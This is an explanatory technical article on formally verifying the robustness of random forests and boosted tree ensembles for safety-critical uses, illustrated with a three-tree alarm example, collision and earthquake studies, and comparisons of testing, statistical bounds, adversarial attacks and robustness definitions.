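# Formal verification of robustness for decision tree ensembles in safety-critical systems

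## Decision tree ensembles and what it means to verify one

A decision tree ensemble is a machine learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees to make one prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the common kinds. Engineers use them mostly on tabular data, where each input is a row of named measurements. Some researchers have proposed them for tasks in which a wrong prediction could injure people, such as detecting that two vehicles will collide. Formal verification checks such a model before it goes into service. It produces either a mathematical proof that the model meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or an input on which the model fails. Most research has concerned robustness, which means roughly that a small disturbance of the input, such as sensor noise, should not change the predicted class.

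### Decision trees and leaf boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature (an input measurement) with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which of two branches to follow. The path ends at a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's output. In a tree that distinguishes several classes, each leaf holds one number per class.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground towards a river bank or similar drop. Four features describe each site: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest drop, the slope of the ground and the peak acceleration during the earthquake. A tree might first check whether the groundwater is deeper than 3 metres and, if it is, whether the slope is greater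 than 1%. One of its leaves would then receive every site with groundwater deeper than 3 metres and a slope of at most 1%, regardless of the other two features.

A leaf box is the set of inputs that reach a given leaf. Each comparison splits the input space at right angles to one axis, so the inputs that satisfy every comparison on the path to a leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box is a rectangle if there are two features and the higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more. If no comparison on the path limits a feature, the box spans that feature's whole range in the input domain. A tree's boxes never overlap, and together they fill the domain. The tree's output is constant inside each box and can change abruptly at the boundaries.

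Some trees compare combinations of features, and their leaf regions need not be axis-aligned boxes. But Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) note in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that the leading software libraries normally build trees with splits that compare a single feature with a threshold, and their own verification method assumes such trees.

### Random forests and boosted ensembles

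A single large tree tends to overfit, matching its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Leo Breiman proposed the random forest as a remedy. The training program grows each tree on a random part of the data, using a random subset of the features, so that the trees make different errors. The forest's output is the mean of the trees' outputs.

A boosted ensemble, which Jerome Friedman introduced under the name gradient boosting machine, grows its trees one after another. If the correct value for a training example is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree trains on the remaining error of 3. For classification, it trains on the gradient of an error measure instead of this difference. Since each tree only has to correct what the earlier ones got wrong, the trees can be shallow, typically between 2 and 10 comparisons deep. In a collision-detection experiment by Törnblom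 and Nadjm-Tehrani, a boosted ensemble of 20 trees of depth 5 classified 93.4% of the test cases correctly, while a random forest of 20 trees needed depth 15 to reach 93.0%. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, compared with up to 32,768 for a tree of depth 15.

Once training is over, a verifier can ignore how the trees came about. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write both kinds of ensemble as the same function,

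f(x) = p(t1(x) + t2(x) + … + tB(x)),

where t1 to tB are the B trees and p is a post-processing step. For a random forest, p divides the sum by B. For a boosted ensemble, p leaves the sum alone, or, in many classifiers with several classes, applies the softmax function, which turns the sums into positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier then chooses the class with the largest entry, an operation called argmax. Neither the division nor the softmax alters which entry is largest, so the predicted class depends only on the raw sums.

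With two classes, a single score is enough. Kumar verifies models built with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library. These models add up log-odds and predict lateral spreading when the sum is above 0, that is, when the probability is above one half. A random forest that averages probabilities compares the mean with one half instead, but subtracting one half from every leaf value turns this into a comparison of the sum with 0. The same verifier can therefore handle both kinds of ensemble, and it needs the leaf boxes, the leaf values and the final rule.

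### A three-tree example

For example, a small alarm system might take two sensor readings, x1 and x2, each scaled between 0 and 1, and raise an alert when the outputs of three trees add up to more than 0.

- Tree A gives +1 if x1 is at most 0.45, and −2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −2 if x1 is at most 0.55, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree C gives −1 if x2 is at most 0.58, +0.5 if x2 is above 0.58 and at most 0.70, and +2 if x2 is above 0.70.

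At the input (0.50, 0.50), tree A gives −2 because 0.50 is above 0.45. Tree B also gives −2, because 0.50 is not above 0.55, and tree C gives −1. The sum is −5, so there is no alert. If the three trees were a random forest, the output would be −5/3 and the decision would be the same.

The possible inputs form a square, with x1 running from left to right and x2 from bottom to top. Tree A cuts the square with a vertical line at 0.45, and tree B with another at 0.55. Between the two lines lies a narrow strip, a tenth of the square's width. Tree C adds horizontal lines at 0.58 and 0.70. The four lines divide the square into nine rectangles, and all inputs in one rectangle reach the same three leaves and so get the same sum (such a set of inputs is an equivalence class). The sums are as follows, with the top of the square in the top row:

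| | x1 at most 0.45 | x1 above 0.45, at most 0.55 | x1 above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 above 0.70** | +1, alert | −2 | +1, alert |
| **x2 above 0.58, at most 0.70** | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| **x2 at most 0.58** | −2 | −5 | −2 |

The alert region consists of the two top corners, separated by the strip, where the system raises no alert however high x2 is. This gap appears only when the three trees' outputs are added, because trees A and B both give −2 in the strip and elsewhere one of them gives +1.

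### Why engineers consider tree ensembles for safety-critical systems

In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight writes that a system is usually called safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously harm the economy or the environment. Standard examples are heart pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Knight argues that the category also includes a program that engineers use to design a bridge, because an error in the program can lead to a defective bridge. On that view, the lateral-spreading classifier would be safety-critical if planners relied on it to decide which foundations to protect, even though it controls no machinery.

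Many systems of this kind take in a short list of measurements, and tree ensembles suit such data. The collision detector in the experiment above has six inputs describing the distance between the two vehicles, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning.

Boosted trees were long the usual first choice for tabular data, but they are no longer generally more accurate than other models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that recent deep learning models matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models (networks pretrained on a very large number of other tables) on small datasets. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared models at their default settings on 1,815 datasets small enough for the foundation model TabPFN. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, conventional neural networks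 on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

The size and structure of the data also matter. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that foundation models matched or beat the others on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Tree-based models and conventional deep learning were still ahead on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital that was absent from the training data. Jiang and colleagues add that boosted trees train much faster than neural networks. They also find that boosted trees tend to do better where the features have skewed distributions, and attribute this to the trees' threshold comparisons, which depend only on the order of the values. An engineer who chooses a tree ensemble today will probably neither lose nor gain much accuracy on most problems.

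The stronger reason to choose tree ensembles in safety-critical work is their simple structure. In their earlier paper, *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani say they chose models for simplicity rather than expressiveness because very expressive software is hard to verify. A tree ensemble performs only comparisons and additions before applying its final rule.

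For single trees there is good evidence that this helps. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it, and verified properties of the tree within seconds using an off-the-shelf solver. For ensembles the case is less clear. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, remark that verification researchers at first left decision trees aside because they were too easy to be interesting, but that this is not necessarily true of ensembles. Each tree is simple, but the number of ways to combine one leaf from every tree grows very quickly. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani expected verification to scale better for random forests than for neural networks, but acknowledged in their 2019 paper that no established benchmark allowed a direct comparison of the two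 on both accuracy and verification. At that point it was plausible that ensembles were easier to verify than equally accurate networks, but nobody had properly measured it.

### Proofs, counterexamples, soundness and completeness

To verify a model, an engineer states the requirement as a precise claim about all inputs in some region. The verifier then analyzes the model's structure and, if it can decide the claim, returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the claim.

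The three-tree alarm illustrates both outcomes. One requirement is that there is no alert whenever x2 is at most 0.70. The two lower rows of the table cover all of these infinitely many inputs, and the highest sum in them is −0.5, which proves the requirement. Another requirement is that there is an alert whenever x2 is above 0.70. The input (0.50, 0.80) refutes it, because the sum is −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, which gives no alert. This counterexample also shows the engineer where to look, in the strip in the middle of the square. No verifier can determine whether the strip is a defect or correctly reflects how the machine behaves, because that depends on facts about the machine itself.

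A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proven when the property is false. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method. The avionics industry's guidance on formal methods defines sound analysis the same way, as quoted in *Relation to safety standards* by AbsInt, which sells software analysis tools. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. An incomplete verifier can fail to reach a verdict or report a violation where none exists, which is called a false alarm.

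Urban and Miné explain that, by Rice's theorem, no fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete for software in general. The designer of a tool has to accept some manual work, limit the tool to a subset of programs, or give up completeness. Tree ensembles are a very limited subset. A trained ensemble has no loops, no memory of earlier inputs, and finitely many leaves, so automatic verifiers that are both sound and complete exist for it. These verifiers may still take an impractical amount of time, so VoTE, the tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, can begin with a fast approximation that is sound but incomplete. If the approximation doesn't prove the property, the property may still hold, and VoTE goes on to an exhaustive analysis.

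Soundness also depends on how faithfully the verifier reproduces the arithmetic of the deployed program. Many tools model this arithmetic with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Urban and Miné ask that such limits be stated openly. In a random forest, the order of operations also matters. One library may add up the trees' outputs and then divide by B, while another divides each output first, and the two can round differently. When a score is very close to the threshold, that difference could change the class, so a proof about one implementation may not hold for the other. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore made VoTE use the same 32-bit numbers and the same order of operations as the libraries that trained their models.

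## Why testing cannot establish robustness

The usual way to check a classifier is to run it on test inputs and count the errors. Testing finds many faults, but it generally can't establish that a model is robust. The argument has four premises:

1. A robustness requirement covers every input in a region.
2. Testers run the model on finitely many inputs.
3. The outputs at the tested inputs do not determine the outputs between them.
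4. Where a failure could kill people, even a rare failure matters.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a model can pass every test and still violate the requirement. Premise 4 is the reason an engineer should care. Premises 2 to 4 all have exceptions, and testing is enough in some of those cases.

The three-tree alarm shows how testing can miss a violation. At the input (0.50, 0.50), it raises no alert. Suppose that each sensor can be off by up to 0.21, and that the engineer wants no alert anywhere in the resulting square, which runs from 0.29 to 0.71 on both axes. The engineer tests a grid with each reading set to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and none of the 25 tests raises an alert. But the grid stops at x2 = 0.70, and the alerts begin just above it. At (0.30, 0.705), for example, the sum is +1 − 2 + 2 = +1, which is an alert. Kumar writes that grid tests in general can detect violations but cannot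 certify that there are none.

### When exhaustive testing works

If a region contains few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani accept exhaustive testing as a way to verify small specifications in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*. If the alarm's two sensors each reported one of 256 levels, there would be 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer could check them in moments.

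The number of inputs grows quickly with the number of features. A system might have six sensors with 1,024 levels each, and noise that can shift every reading by up to 51 levels in either direction, or about 5% of the range. Each reading can then take 103 values, so the region around a single input contains 103⁶, or about 1.2 trillion, combinations. At a million predictions per second, testing every combination takes two weeks for one region and more than a century for 3,000 regions. The number of combinations is far larger for images. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani count 2⁷⁸⁴ noisy versions of each image, even when the noise changes a pixel's brightness by only about 0.5%.

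Testing only part of the region around an input can make a model look more robust than it is. In their first digit experiment, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani allowed noise only inside a 5 × 5 pixel window, which they moved across the image. A random forest of 25 trees of depth 10 was robust on 74.8% of the test images. When they later allowed noise on all pixels at once, the figure for a forest of the same size fell to 25.7%.

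A tester could also try to cover the model's structure instead of its inputs. Conventional software testing often aims to execute every branch of a program at least once. For the alarm, the three tests (0.30, 0.50), (0.60, 0.65) and (0.30, 0.80) reach every leaf of every tree. But the output depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches, and none of these tests falls in the middle strip, so full branch coverage misses the gap between the two alert corners.

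One test in each of the alarm's nine rectangles would determine its output for every input, because the sum is constant within a rectangle. But the tester would have to read the thresholds from the trees to know where the rectangles are and that there are no others, which is already a small formal verification.

### Between the tested inputs

For some models, an engineer can test a few inputs and infer how the model classifies those in between. Suppose a model's score can change by at most 4 for each unit of distance, and a tested input scores 1 above the decision threshold. Every input less than a quarter of a unit away must then get the same class. Enough tests of this kind could cover a whole region.

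Tree ensembles have no such limit on how fast the score changes. In the alarm, any increase in x1 from 0.45 lowers the sum by 3. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary feed-forward neural networks do not have these jumps. Premise 3 is therefore especially strong for trees.

A glitch is a pattern in which the output drops and then recovers, or rises and then falls back, as one feature increases over a short range. A tester who tries only the two ends of the range sees the same class at both and has no reason to suspect the middle. The alarm has such a glitch. With x2 fixed at 0.80, the sum is +1 at x1 = 0.44, −2 at 0.50 and +1 again at 0.56. Testing the corners of a region can miss the change too. Around the input (0.43, 0.85) with a perturbation size of 0.13, the centre and all four corners of the box give an alert, but a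 strip running through the box gives none.

Trained models contain glitches too. Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to estimate from cell images whether a breast lump is malignant. One of its features is the average number of concave points on the cells' outlines, and a higher value usually means cancer is more likely. With the other features held at certain values, a small increase in this feature made the predicted likelihood of cancer fall sharply, and a further small increase made it jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers' search tool found glitches in almost every model they examined. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data is scarce, but have not yet tested this.

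### Accuracy and robustness in the collision study

The vehicle collision study by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured test-set scores and robustness on the same models. They used a simulator to generate 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples of two vehicles moving along curved paths. Each sample has six inputs, scaled so that positions, speeds and directions run from 0 to 1 and rotation speeds from −1 to 1. For each test sample, they then used VoTE to determine whether the model misclassified any point reached by changing each input by up to 0.05.

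The most accurate random forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, correctly classified about 2,835 of the 3,000 test samples (94.5%) but was robust at only about 888 (29.6%). More than two thirds of the correctly classified samples had a misclassified input close by.

Deeper trees made the models more accurate but less robust. The depth-5 forest in this table comes from the Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani follow-up study on the same dataset.

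| Ensemble of 25 trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robust test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 85.7% | 65.5% |
| Random forest | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% |
| Random forest | 15 | 92.9% | 35.1% |
| Random forest | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% |
| Boosted ensemble | 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% |
| Boosted ensemble | 10 | 95.7% | 34.0% |
| Boosted ensemble | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% |

Test accuracy is not a reliable guide to robustness. An engineer who chose the most accurate of these forests would pick the least robust one, but in the digit experiment with the moving window, larger ensembles were mostly both more accurate and more robust.

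The researchers suspected that the collision models had overfitted to noiseless data, so they added 25 noisy copies of each training sample, 750,000 in all, with random noise of up to 0.05 on every input. This made most of the models more robust, but every model still had many failures. Robustness rose from 29.6% to 32.7% for the forest of 25 trees of depth 20, while its accuracy fell to 93.7%. The largest gain in robustness was 10.5 percentage points, for a forest of 20 trees of depth 10. The deepest boosted ensembles became slightly less robust, with one falling from 33.8% to 32.5%. The retrained forests also took longer to verify.

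Some of these failures may not be defects. Two vehicles that narrowly miss each other might collide if one were going 5% faster, and the model would then be right to change its answer. The study doesn't separate such cases from errors. Chandra and colleagues tried to separate the two on a different dataset, using much smaller perturbations. An existing verifier found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 sampled test points. In 35 cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of class was to be expected. In 86 cases there were too few nearby examples to judge. In the other 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, so the data didn't support a change of class.

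### What random tests can show

Random tests support a precise claim, but a weaker one than a proof does. Suppose a share p of the inputs in a region violates the requirement, and a tester draws n inputs from the region independently. Each draw misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so all n miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the box around (0.50, 0.50), the alerts fill two rectangles, each 0.16 wide and 0.01 high. Their combined area is 0.0032, and the box's area is 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.1764, so p is about 1.8%. If the tester draws 100 inputs uniformly from the box, the chance of missing every violation is about 0.982¹⁰⁰, or 16%.

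In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to reason backwards from the results. After n tests without a failure, the tester can rule out every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "3 divided by n" rule. After n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

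If 100 tests of the alarm all passed, the tester could conclude that at most about 3% of the box violates the requirement. That would be correct, since the true share is 1.8%, but the requirement would still be false. More tests would lower the bound, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

The rule also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in service. Uniform sampling treats every part of the box as equally likely. Suppose a fault holds the second sensor's reading just above 0.70, while x1 still varies uniformly between 0.29 and 0.71. The system then raises a false alert whenever x1 is outside the middle strip, which is 76% of the time. The uniform tests did not measure this rate. A proof for the whole box would cover this case because it doesn't depend on how likely each input is.

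### How rare is rare enough

Someone could reply that no engineered system is perfect, and that a very low failure rate should be acceptable. This is reasonable, and the difficulty is then how low the rate has to be. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. If the program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same probability p, its probability of failing at least once in t hours is

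1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A system that processes 10 inputs per second handles 360,000 of them in a 10-hour mission. To keep the probability of failure during the mission below 10⁻⁹, it can fail on at most about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers running such a system at normal speed would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel.

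Even much weaker targets require very long tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider the lowest level of reliability that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises for critical software, 100,000 hours without a failure. Reaching 99% confidence in this level takes nearly 500,000 hours of failure-free operation, or more than 50 years for one copy of the software. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high levels of reliability. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is dependable enough.

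This problem affects tree ensembles less because they have no memory of earlier inputs. A tester can run one much faster than it would run in the machine it will control. At a million predictions per second, 10¹⁵ tests would take about 32 years on one processor, or roughly 12 days on a thousand. Butler and Finelli allow a similar exception for slow systems. In their example, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 16 days of testing. So computing time alone doesn't rule out statistical testing of a classifier.

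The input distribution is a harder problem. In the alarm's box, a violation requires x2 to lie in a slice that takes up 2.4% of its range. If a failure in a larger model required each of ten coordinates to lie in such a slice, failures would fill about 6 in 10¹⁷ of the region. Random testing at a million tests per second would take more than 500 years, on average, to find one. If the ten readings varied uniformly and independently, an engineer could accept that risk, since it is below the limit of 2.8 in 10¹⁵. But a rise in temperature might shift all ten sensors in the same direction and put every reading in its slice at once. To trust the statistical figure, the engineer would have to know how the ten sensors' errors depend on one another, including in very rare conditions. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani similarly say that random sampling may be unacceptable as an argument in a safety case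 unless someone can establish mathematically how the samples relate to the required safety property.

### Adversarial attacks as tests

An adversarial attack is a program that uses the model's responses to search for a small input change that makes the model err. It can find failures that random testing would almost never hit, and every failure it finds is a genuine counterexample. If it finds none, however, either the model is robust or the attack is poorly suited to that model.

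Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how much attacks can differ. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets and attacked them with three methods. ZOO changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, uses the model's scores to estimate how steeply its error rises in each direction, and moves the input accordingly. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that push the model closer to an error. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class and searches for the boundary where that class changes. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.30 standard deviations. The robustness index in the table is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to that maximum.

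| Model and task | Accuracy without attack | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost, network intrusion | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Random forest, network intrusion | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

Square Attack broke the XGBoost phishing detector, but a tester who used only ZOO would conclude that the detector was almost perfectly robust. ZOO missed the weakness because the model's output is flat inside each leaf box. In the alarm, changing x1 from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the sum at −5, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero and has no direction to follow. Raising the number of ZOO's search steps from 20 to 200 left the phishing model's index unchanged. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiments with five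 random seeds, XGBoost's index was on average more than 0.5 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack on every dataset.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The attacks used different numbers of queries, and HopSkipJump ran on only 120 examples, compared with 300 for the other two. All three could also produce impossible inputs, such as a network record whose byte count doesn't fit its packet count, so some of the failures might never occur in real traffic. These problems affect the exact figures, but they alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on the phishing model.

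The index under Square Attack isn't a guaranteed minimum either. Rajhans and Khawarev expect that attacks with more queries would probably lower the figures further. Leaving impossible inputs aside, an attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness. Running a strong attack first can still save time, because a single counterexample shows that the model fails the requirement and there is no need to search for a proof. If the attack fails, the engineer needs a method that accounts for every input in the region.

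## What "robust" means exactly

Before a verifier can account for every input in a region, an engineer has to write the robustness requirement as a formula. Most researchers use a formula about a single input x, usually from a test set that also gives its correct class y. A classifier c is locally robust at x, for a perturbation size ε, if

for every input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, c(x′) = y,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. Since x is at distance 0 from itself, the classifier also has to be correct at x.

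### Stability and correctness

Replacing y in the formula with c(x), the class the model predicts at x, gives a weaker property called stability. The predicted class must then stay the same within ε of x, but it may be wrong. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues note in *Beyond Robustness* (2021) that a model that assigns every input to one class is stable everywhere but useless.

Papers differ on which of the two properties they call robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani require the correct class, whereas Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, require only an unchanged one. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, avoid the ambiguity by sorting test inputs into four groups, which they take from earlier work by Ranzato and Zanella:

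| | Same class throughout the region | Class changes within the region |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct at x** | robust | fragile |
| **Wrong at x** | vulnerable | broken |

The two definitions disagree only about the vulnerable inputs, where the model is consistently wrong.

A model's verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and at which a verifier has proven it locally robust. This can't be higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, and if the verifier is incomplete, it can be lower than the true share of correctly classified, robust inputs. The figure means little without ε and the distance measure. For example, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports 78% for a boosted ensemble of 200 trees that classifies handwritten digits, when every pixel may change by up to a fifth of the brightness range.

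### Four measures of distance

Researchers mostly use four distances, written L0, L1, L2 and L∞. In the three-tree alarm, the input (0.50, 0.50) gives no alert. An alert requires both moving x1 out of the middle strip, a change of 0.05, and raising x2 above 0.70, a change of a little more than 0.20.

| Distance | What it measures | From (0.50, 0.50) to the nearest alert |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that change | 2 |
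| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| L2 | length of the straight line | √(0.05² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.206 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.20 |

The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, so the last column lists the alarm's robust radius at (0.50, 0.50) under each measure.

The L0 entry is exact, but the other three are limits that inputs giving an alert can approach but never reach. The point (0.45, 0.70) is exactly 0.20 away in L∞ and gives no alert, because tree C changes its output only when x2 is above 0.70. The point (0.45, 0.7001) gives an alert, as does every point between the two. Each comparison sends a value equal to the threshold to the "at most" side, so a leaf box includes its upper edge on each feature but not its lower edge. Chen and colleagues therefore write the boxes as half-open intervals.

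When ε equals the radius, robustness depends on whether the output changes at exactly that distance. At (0.50, 0.50) the radius is 0.20, and the alarm is still robust for an L∞ perturbation of exactly that size. At (0.50, 0.80) the radius is 0.05, but an alert occurs at exactly that distance, at (0.45, 0.80), so the alarm is not robust for ε = 0.05. It would be robust under Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's definition, which allows only changes strictly smaller than ε. The difference hardly matters for continuous sensor readings, but it matters a lot for features that take whole numbers, because they can't change by less than 1 and so ε = 1 would allow no change to them.

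The largest single change (L∞) is never more than the straight-line distance (L2), which is never more than the sum of the changes (L1). A proof for L∞ therefore also covers L2 and L1 at the same ε, but a proof for L1 or L2 may not cover L∞. For example, with ε = 0.22, the alarm is robust at (0.50, 0.50) in L1 but not in L∞.

L∞ suits noise that affects every sensor independently, and it is convenient for trees because its region is a box, like the leaf regions. L0 suits an attacker who has taken over a few sensors and can make them report anything. The three norms other than L0 compare changes in different features, so they only make sense if the engineer has scaled the features sensibly; otherwise, a metre of groundwater depth counts the same as one percentage point of slope.

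### Finding the radius by binary search

An engineer can find the robust radius using a verifier that only checks whether the model is robust for a given perturbation size ε. If the model is robust for one ε, it is robust for every smaller one, so each check can halve the range that contains the radius.

For the alarm at (0.50, 0.50), suppose the engineer already knows of an alert at an L∞ distance of 0.5, so the radius is between 0 and 0.5. The verifier finds a counterexample for ε = 0.25, proves robustness for 0.125 and 0.1875, and finds another counterexample for 0.21875. After these four queries, the radius is between 0.1875 and 0.21875. Each further query halves the gap, so nine queries determine the radius to within 0.001. The counterexamples can speed this up. If the first one is (0.40, 0.72), at a distance of 0.22, the upper limit drops to 0.22 instead of 0.25.

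Chen and colleagues point out that an approximate verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown", is also useful. If the engineer treats "unknown" as a failure, the largest ε for which the verifier proves robustness is a guaranteed lower bound on the radius. A successful adversarial attack gives an upper bound.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

It would be convenient to prove robustness for all inputs at once. Under the simplest definition of global robustness, any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class. But no classifier that uses two classes on a connected domain can satisfy this, however small ε is. (A domain is connected if it has no gaps, as when each feature can take any real value in an interval.)

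This is because any path between two inputs from different classes can be marked with points less than ε apart. The class must change between some pair of neighbouring points, and that pair violates the requirement. In the alarm, suppose x2 stays at 0.80 while x1 moves from 0.30 to 0.50 in steps of 0.04. The alarm gives an alert up to x1 = 0.42 but not from 0.46 onwards, so those two inputs violate global robustness for ε = 0.05. Smaller steps give a violating pair for any smaller ε. Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that some input must have a robust radius of zero, as (0.45, 0.80) does here.

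The argument holds only if a path without gaps larger than ε connects the inputs. If each feature takes discrete values and ε is smaller than the distance between them, global robustness holds trivially, because no feature can change. If ε is large enough for a feature to move to the next value, the problem returns. A classifier could be globally robust if the inputs that can occur form groups more than ε apart, but an engineer would have to justify excluding the inputs in between.

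Izza and Marques-Silva prove a theorem that refutes any claim of robustness at every input, and they conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile. Their example is a classifier trained on five numbers between 0 and 1, which switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training input is 0.7, so a tester who checked only the training inputs would declare the model robust for every ε below 0.0054, even though the robustness radius at the switch is zero. But the proofs at the five training inputs are still true, so an engineer who claims robustness only at those inputs is correct. Any useful classifier also has a boundary somewhere. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students above a certain grade, where two applicants with almost identical grades can get different decisions.

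One way to repair the definition is to exempt inputs near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the model abstain, and requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless the model abstains on at least one. A model can meet this requirement by returning a class only where it is stable for ε/2. If it returns a class for two inputs within ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so all three have the same class. Calzavara and colleagues describe a similar construction for any classifier, including tree ensembles. They compute a part of the input space where the model is certainly stable, and the model abstains everywhere else.

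With ε = 0.10 in L∞, the alarm would abstain within 0.05 of any change of class. The middle strip is only 0.10 wide, so the alarm would abstain everywhere in the strip above x2 = 0.70. A model that always abstains meets the requirement too, so an engineer also needs to know how often a model answers correctly and what the surrounding system does when it abstains.

Another repair uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires that if the model classifies an input with high confidence, all nearby inputs get the same class. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) found this too strict, because it can fail even for networks that seem secure. Its weaker version requires two nearby inputs to have the same class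 only if the model is confident about both. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the lowest confidence level at which the classifier becomes globally robust.

All three works concern neural networks, whose confidence falls gradually towards the boundary, whereas the confidence of a tree ensemble can jump. Suppose the alarm's sums are log-odds. Every alert then has a sum of +1, which gives 73% confidence, while a sum of −2 means no alert, with 88% confidence. If "confident" means above 80%, the alarm fails the 2024 requirement for every ε, because inputs with 88% confidence lie right beside inputs that trigger alerts. It passes the weaker requirement for every ε, but only because no alert counts as confident. If the threshold is 70%, it fails both requirements. Confidence is therefore a less natural fix for trees than abstention, and most work on tree ensembles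 has stayed with local robustness at chosen inputs.

### Choosing the perturbations

For sensor noise, ε should be based on what the engineer knows about the sensor. Researchers often choose it for other reasons. In their second collision study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used 0.05 to make the results comparable with those of the first. They describe this as a 5% change, but for the rotation speeds, which run from −1 to 1, it is 2.5% of the range.

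Setting a separate limit for each feature solves this problem. An engineer might allow a depth reading to be off by half a metre and a slope reading by 0.2 percentage points, or allow a sensor to read too low but never too high. The region is still a box, so a verifier for L∞ needs little or no modification.

Calzavara and colleagues combine a limit on the size of each change with a budget, the number of features an attacker can alter. In most of their experiments, the attacker can alter one feature by at most 0.03, 0.07 or 0.15 of its range, depending on the dataset. The budget can matter more than the size of the change. At (0.50, 0.50), no change to a single reading triggers the alarm, however large.

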